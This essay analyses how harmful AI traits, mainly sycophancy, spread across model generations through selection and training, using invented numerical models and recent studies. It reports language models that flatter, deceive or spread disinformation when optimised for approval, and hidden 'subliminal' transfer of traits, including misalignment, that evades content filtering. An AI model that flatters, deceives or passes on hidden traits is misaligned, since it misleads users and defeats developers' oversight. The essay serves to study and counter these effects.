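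Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people use a chatbot that flatters in 20 per cent of its answers and 50 use one that flatters in 60 per cent. The average user is flattered in 40 per cent of answers. If ten people switch to the more flattering chatbot, the average rises to 44 per cent, although neither chatbot has changed. If both companies then train on users' ratings and each chatbot becomes 4 points more flattering, the average reaches 48 per cent. Selection, through switching, and attraction, through training, each contribute half the rise, and users' taste for flattery causes both.

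Selection and attraction could also work against each other. In its first post, OpenAI distinguishes short-term feedback from long-term satisfaction and admits that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable and unsettling. People might give a thumbs-up to one flattering answer and still tire of a chatbot that flatters them every day. Training on ratings would then make models more flattering, while users would tend to choose blunter ones.

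In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for an audience's approval in simulated sales, elections and social media, and measured both their success and their harmful behaviour.

| Setting | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
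| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These changes occurred even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. If models are the individuals, this is attraction caused by an audience's preferences rather than selection, because El and Zou report the effects of optimising models for approval, not of successful models displacing unsuccessful ones. They nevertheless describe the pressure as competition. The traits are deception and disinformation rather than flattery, and the audiences were simulated. The percentages are relative, so the largest could reflect a small starting rate. For instance, a rise from 1 to 2.9 misleading posts in 100 would be an increase of 190 per cent.

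### Training on other models' outputs

OpenAI says in its second post that it trains its models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". A flattering model could therefore pass its flattery to later models through the text it writes. Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment shows that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference even from text that doesn't mention it.

If student models simply resemble their teachers, training them on their teachers' outputs makes flattery more common only through selection among teachers, where flattering models teach more students than blunt ones do.

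Attraction could also contribute to flattery. If developers keep only the responses that people like best, and people like flattering responses, students will tend to flatter more than their teachers do. Models can also influence one another through the criteria used in training. In the rubric experiment, Claude Opus wrote criteria that rewarded agreement, and the Llama models trained under them became more agreeable than those trained under the opposite criteria. It would be odd to call Claude a parent of those models, because it supplied no text for them to imitate.

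None of the flattery studies described here measures how much flattery passes between models in this way. An experimenter could measure it by training identical student models on the outputs of a flattering teacher and a blunt one, with both teachers answering questions that give no occasion for flattery.

### Dividing the change between the causes

Working out how much each of these causes contributed to a rise in flattery would require a record of which models descend from which, the number of people who used each one, and each model's score on the same flattery test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages could serve as that test, but their study does not trace descent or adoption. Cheng and colleagues measured what users say they would do. OpenAI described one update without publishing numbers. These sources show that several causes can promote flattery, but they can't support a claim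 such as that two thirds of it comes from training and a third from release decisions.

Companies probably hold much of the missing information about their own models. Outsiders could collect some of it for open models, but closed products such as ChatGPT may have a different history.

### Breeding or natural selection?

The same evidence bears on a dispute about whether AI systems evolve like farm animals or wild ones. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

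Boudry replies that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers want them to be helpful and obedient, and he regards sycophancy as one result of that pressure. Müller and his co-authors object that AI systems have many selectors, and that platforms may favour engagement even if the original developer favoured docility. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, who often didn't realise what they were selecting.

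Both sides can accept that developers and users do most of the selecting for flattery. The Price equation doesn't distinguish breeding from natural selection, because it uses the covariance between flattery and number of descendants, whatever the cause of that covariance. That difference does matter for control. Boudry traces the harm done by engagement-seeking AI to human intentions such as making a profit, but the GPT-4o update fits that description poorly. OpenAI released a trait that its own guidelines discouraged, so people can select for a trait without intending to produce it.

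The comparison with breeding also explains little about transformation. A traditional dog breeder decides which dogs have puppies but cannot rewrite what the puppies inherit, whereas an AI developer can both choose between models and retrain them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes the related point that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. Boudry says that laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining models and selecting against it in later releases, and treats this as a sign of domestication. Only the second response is selection, and the rubric experiment shows that training alone can change how much a model flatters.

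Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can still go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders judged animals by their visible traits for millennia. The GPT-4o episode partly supports both sides. OpenAI's tests of behaviour missed a trait that was obvious within days of release, but OpenAI noticed the problem and removed the update. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

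Flattery also differs from most traits that farmers select, such as milk yield, because it affects the judgement of the people doing the selecting. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers more highly. Developers use ratings like these to train models and to decide which ones to release.

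## Does the distinction still guide action against harmful traits?

Two explanations can fit the same past data equally well and still predict different results from an intervention, so the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to reduce a harmful trait.

In the invented record, the share of flattering assistants rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Selection explains the rise if flattering assistants leave 71 per cent more copies than blunt ones, and attraction explains it equally well if an eighth of blunt assistants' copies turn flattering. Suppose developers then stop favouring flattering assistants, so that all assistants leave the same number of copies. The share stays at 30 per cent if selection caused the rise. If attraction caused it, an eighth of the blunt assistants' copies still turn flattering, and the share rises to 39 per cent in the next round of copying.

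Suppose developers keep their preferences but repair the copying process so that every copy matches its original. If attraction caused the rise, the share of flattering assistants stays at 30 per cent. If selection caused it, flattering assistants still leave more copies, and their share rises to 42 per cent.

The table shows the share one generation later. Its last column assumes that both processes caused the rise, with 7 per cent of blunt assistants' copies turning flattering and a copying advantage of 0.3.

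| What developers do | Selection alone | Attraction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 39% | 40% |
| Remove the copying advantage | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Block the transformation | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If developers do nothing, the three forecasts are within 3 points of one another, so knowing the cause hardly helps to predict next year's flattery. Developers do need to know the cause to stop the rise, and a wrong guess matters more as time passes. After five generations, flattery reaches 86 per cent if selection is the cause and developers only repair the copying, and 64 per cent if attraction is the cause and they only remove the copying advantage.

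These predictions assume that changing one rate does not affect the other, which may not be true. For example, a company that can no longer attract users by releasing its most flattering candidate might train all its candidates to be more flattering.

### Which levers act on which process?

The table sorts the main levers, counting models as the individuals.

| Lever | Who usually controls it | Process it acts on |
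|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Developers | Selection |
| Rankings of models | Websites and app stores | Selection |
| Purchasing rules | Companies and public bodies | Selection |
| User incentives, such as price | Developers and their competitors | Selection |
| Training data | Developers | Attraction |
| Training objectives | Developers | Attraction |
| Base model for each new version | Developers | Attraction |
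| Instructions for rewriting prompts | Whoever runs the agents | Attraction |
| Reward model | Developers | Both |

Outsiders influence AI traits mostly through selection. A hospital that refuses to buy chatbots above a certain rate of flattery changes which models spread, but it cannot retrain them. Its rule may still lead a supplier to retrain its chatbot to qualify.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) suggests that selection by the public may have limited influence. In its mathematical model, an AI's owner and the public take turns filtering the AI's outputs before the next round of training. If the two share any favourite outputs, only those survive in the long run. If they share none, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences determine which of them remain.

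Suppose an owner likes formal and neutral answers equally and flattering ones less, while the public likes flattering answers best, neutral ones next and formal ones least. Eventually every answer is neutral. But this result relies on Falahati and colleagues' assumption that each new model reproduces its filtered training data perfectly, which rules out attraction. If training itself made answers more flattering, flattering answers might persist despite the owner's preference.

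The choice of base model is harder to classify. Choosing between two existing base models is selection. But a developer can also decide whether to start each new version from the original model or from the latest version, and this affects how traits change across versions.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested that decision. They gave a model a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained a series of successors, each on text written by the one before. Each model had only one successor, so there was no selection among models. When they restarted from the original model each time and used ordinary fine-tuning, the seven traits mostly held steady or faded. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

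Traits grew much more reliably with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues took the favoured answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and continued each round from the latest model's parameters. When they started each round from the original parameters instead, the growth mostly stopped. Restarting may therefore be a useful way to counter attraction, although they tried preference training on only four traits, which did not include sycophancy.

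A reward model affects both attraction and selection if a developer uses it to train models and to choose which trained candidate to release. Replacing it then changes what training does to each candidate and which one the developer releases. Even if the developer uses it only in training, it can affect qualities that people didn't mean it to score.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which one language model, the judge, scores the answers of another, the student. They gave the judge a favourite animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The student wrote only lists of numbers or invented syllables and never saw anything the judge wrote. Each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it.

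Kim and Choi isolated the judge's influence by comparing pairs of initially identical students whose judges had different favourite animals. In 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, they found statistically convincing evidence that the student's preference had moved towards its own judge's favourite. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed.

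The effects were small, and several of the clearest shifts in preference barely changed which animal the students named. But judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers did influence students' answers in some cases. A developer who treats a reward model only as a way to rank outputs may therefore overlook how it changes the model being trained.

### How much correction is enough?

Suppose a harmful variant has a copying advantage, and developers correct some of its copies by retraining them. Harmful assistants leave 1 + *s* copies for every one that a harmless assistant leaves, and developers make a fraction *v* of the harmful assistants' copies harmless. If *h* is the harmful share, there are 1 + *sh* copies per assistant, of which *h*(1 + *s*)(1 − *v*) are still harmful after correction. So:

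new *h* = *h*(1 + *s*)(1 − *v*) ÷ (1 + *sh*)

The share stops changing when 1 + *sh* equals (1 + *s*)(1 − *v*). Rearranging gives:

*h* = 1 − *v*(1 + *s*)/*s*

This reverses the earlier balance at *u*/*s*, where copying produced the harmful variant and selection removed it.

With an *s* of 0.25 and a *v* of 0.1, the harmful share settles at 50 per cent. If 50 of 100 assistants are harmful, they leave 62.5 copies on average. Developers correct 6.25 of these, leaving 56.25 harmful copies. The harmless assistants leave 50 copies, and the corrected copies bring the harmless total to 56.25, so exactly half of the 112.5 copies are harmful.

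| Copying advantage (*s*) | Fraction of harmful copies corrected (*v*) | Final harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.125 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0% |

The harmful variant disappears if *v* is at least *s*/(1 + *s*), because a harmful assistant then leaves, on average, no more harmful copies than a harmless assistant leaves harmless ones. This threshold is 20 per cent when *s* is 0.25 and about 11 per cent when *s* is 0.125.

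Reducing the copying advantage of harmful assistants and correcting harmful copies can reinforce each other. If developers correct nothing, halving the advantage only delays their takeover. Starting from 20 per cent, harmful assistants become a majority after 12 generations instead of 7, and eventually take over completely. But if developers already correct a tenth of the harmful copies, halving the advantage cuts their final share from 50 to 10 per cent.

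Correction also becomes more effective as the copying advantage shrinks. Correcting one more copy in a hundred lowers the final share by 5 percentage points when *s* is 0.25 and by 9 when it is 0.125. Once the correction rate passes the threshold, correcting more copies or further reducing the copying advantage only makes the variant disappear sooner.

That can still be worthwhile, because the decline is very slow near the threshold. When *s* is 0.25 and *v* is exactly 0.2, a harmful share of 50 per cent takes 8 generations to halve and 32 to reach 10 per cent. Raising *v* to 0.3 brings it below 10 per cent in 9 generations. A company that releases only a few models a year should therefore aim well above the threshold.

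The threshold exists only if all copies of harmless assistants are harmless. Suppose *s* is 0.25 and *v* is 0.2, but 1 per cent of the harmless assistants' copies turn harmful. The harmful share then settles at about 18 per cent instead of zero. Developers who thought selection was the only cause would wrongly expect their correction to eliminate the trait. They would also need to find out what was making those copies harmful.

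### Why filtering outputs may not correct copies

Removing text that shows a harmful trait may not stop a model from picking up that trait from another model's outputs. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, a student model's preference for owls rose sharply although it trained only on numbers written by a teacher model that preferred owls. They call this subliminal learning, and they also found it when teachers wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment, a tendency to act against people's intentions.

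"Subliminal Learning" gives a mathematical reason why the content of the training text may not matter. If a student model starts with the same parameters its teacher had before acquiring the trait, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Filtering texts by their content can't prevent this, because the remaining texts still come from the same teacher.

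Natural language can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher model. Paraphrases of text unrelated to dolphins raised the students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points.

A developer could try to calculate which training texts are responsible for a trait, instead of reading them for signs of it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data pushed a model towards a preference. For one model with a preference for dogs, training on only the highest-scoring 30 per cent of the number sequences reproduced the full effect, and removing high-scoring sequences greatly reduced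 it. The same method worked much less well for elephants, and scoring whole sequences hardly worked at all for most preferences in another model.

Weckbecker and colleagues got better results by ignoring individual tokens than by dropping whole sequences. The most effective method found the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different text. But the method requires those other teachers, and a developer may not have them or know which traits to compare.

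### How far does subliminal learning reach?

If subliminal learning happens only in unusual conditions, developers may not need to worry about it much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

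Nief and colleagues also found that how often a student model showed a learned preference depended on the system prompt. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model after training all of its parameters, which shows that it does not require LoRA. Preferences also passed between models that differed in starting parameters, training text, size or design, which challenges the idea that teacher and student must have the same starting parameters.

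Transfer between different models was usually much weaker, however. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the preference was typically about 35 percentage points higher than in the student's matched control. When starting parameters and the order of training data both differed, only 19 per cent of students exceeded every control student, and the typical gain over the matched control was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

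*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families, using number data and three animals. So the risk seems greatest when a company trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one, and much less certain when the models are unrelated. Most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, and harmful traits could behave differently.

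A trait can also survive many rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to prefer owls, then produced ten generations of students. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, and the original model never did. The students mentioned them in 56 per cent of answers after one generation and 21 per cent after ten. Two of the three lineages came from teachers the researchers had chosen because many of their outputs passed the filter, so other teachers might pass on the trait less well.

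Selection could not slow this decline because each generation had only one student and there was no choice among lineages, but it might do so in a population. After the large initial drop, the rate fell by an average of 14 per cent per generation at first and 7 per cent later. If these losses worked like the correction rate *v*, a copying advantage of about 0.16 would offset the larger loss and about 0.08 the smaller. The comparison is loose, because Vo and colleagues measured a share of answers within a lineage, not a share of models in a population. But it suggests that a trait that fades slowly without selection could persist if people favoured it even slightly.

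### Testing the teacher

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that wrote it, since reading a model's outputs may not reveal which traits it passes on. A developer could then refuse to train on the outputs of a model that flatters too much. This is selection among teacher models, so it works only if the developer can tell which teachers have the trait.

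Detecting a trait in a teacher isn't always easy. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in the test, but the students' internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original teachers. Adding the shift from one of these students to the untouched original model made it mention owls, even without a system prompt. A developer should therefore test a teacher under several prompts, including the one under which its students will train.

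A teacher's own behaviour may also be a poor predictor of how much of a trait it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained models to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. The resulting teachers preferred bears about equally, but those trained on documents with the statement at the end passed on considerably more of the preference.

These tests also require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that does not. A teacher model generates several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. A skill that matters for some tasks changes the copies by very different amounts, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount. The method therefore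 looks for changes that vary little between copies.

In an invented example, three copies move 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction that represents a skill, and 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in a direction that represents a trait. The average movement is 6 units for the skill and 1 for the trait. But dividing each average by the variance across copies gives about 0.6 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the trait now scores higher.

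The developer can then exaggerate that change to see how it affects the model's answers, and remove it if it is harmful. In tests with animal preferences, Egan and colleagues recovered the preferences and suppressed them with little effect on the models' ability to do their tasks. However, the method always finds some consistent change, whether or not it is harmful, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also requires access to the models' parameters, which outsiders usually lack for closed models.

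### Is it worth finding out which process is responsible?

The distinction matters even when a single developer controls both training and release, because the developer still needs to know which of the two will work against a harmful trait. OpenAI, for instance, controls both. When it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o, it removed that model from use but did not change the training process that produced it. If OpenAI had trained the next model in the same way, that model might well have been just as flattering.

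In other cases, some people control selection and others control attraction, or nobody fully controls one of them. In Harris's model of self-designing AI systems, for example, people control only selection, so he advises basing it on objective tests.

A single bias, such as users' taste for flattery, can work through both selection and attraction. A developer who could change that taste would not need to separate its two effects. In the invented case with both processes, halving the strength of each would reduce the next generation's flattering share from 40 to 35 per cent, about as much as removing either one completely.

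Developers usually can't change what users like, so they have to weaken its effects on training and release decisions. A company that stops training on users' ratings but still releases whichever candidate users like best has dealt with only one of these effects. To predict how much that will help, the company needs to know how much of the harmful trait's rise came from training and how much from release decisions.

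The most serious practical objection is that acting on both processes may take less effort than finding out which one is responsible. This is often true. If a harmful model is already in use and an older one is available, a company should switch back first and investigate later. The same applies whenever acting on both processes is easy and has few side effects.

They are not always easy, though, and changing what people select for can also do damage. Accuracy collapsed in Pilgrim and colleagues' market when only tokens had a price, and a rule against flattery could similarly favour needlessly harsh chatbots.

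Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the release rule takes 10 units of effort and changing the training takes 40. The developer knows that only one process is responsible but thinks each is equally likely. Making both changes would take 50 units. A reliable diagnosis would let the developer make only the right change, which would take 25 units on average, so the diagnosis would be worth up to 25 units of effort.

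The developer could instead change the release rule first, for 10, and change the training, for another 40, only if that fails. Half the time it will fail, so the average cost is 30. Compared with this plan, a diagnosis saves only 5 on average, though it also prevents the harm that flattery would do during the extra generation when the first attempt fails.

The attempt also tests which explanation is right, because the share of flattering models should stay at 30 per cent if selection was responsible and rise to 39 per cent if attraction was. With a random sample of 100 models, sampling error could easily hide that difference, but a sample of 400 would usually reveal it.

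Diagnosing whether selection or attraction is behind a harmful trait is most valuable when the likely remedies are expensive or harmful, when a failed attempt would do a lot of damage, or when the trait keeps coming back after developers remove it. It is less valuable when both processes are already known to be strong, because developers will probably need to counter both anyway.

The cost of a diagnosis also depends on who needs it. A company that has kept its old models and rejected candidates can give them all the same flattery test, which probably costs far less than retraining. A hospital that buys chatbots can't do this and doesn't control training. But it would still benefit from the diagnosis, because if training makes every supplier's next model more flattering, switching suppliers will help only for a while.
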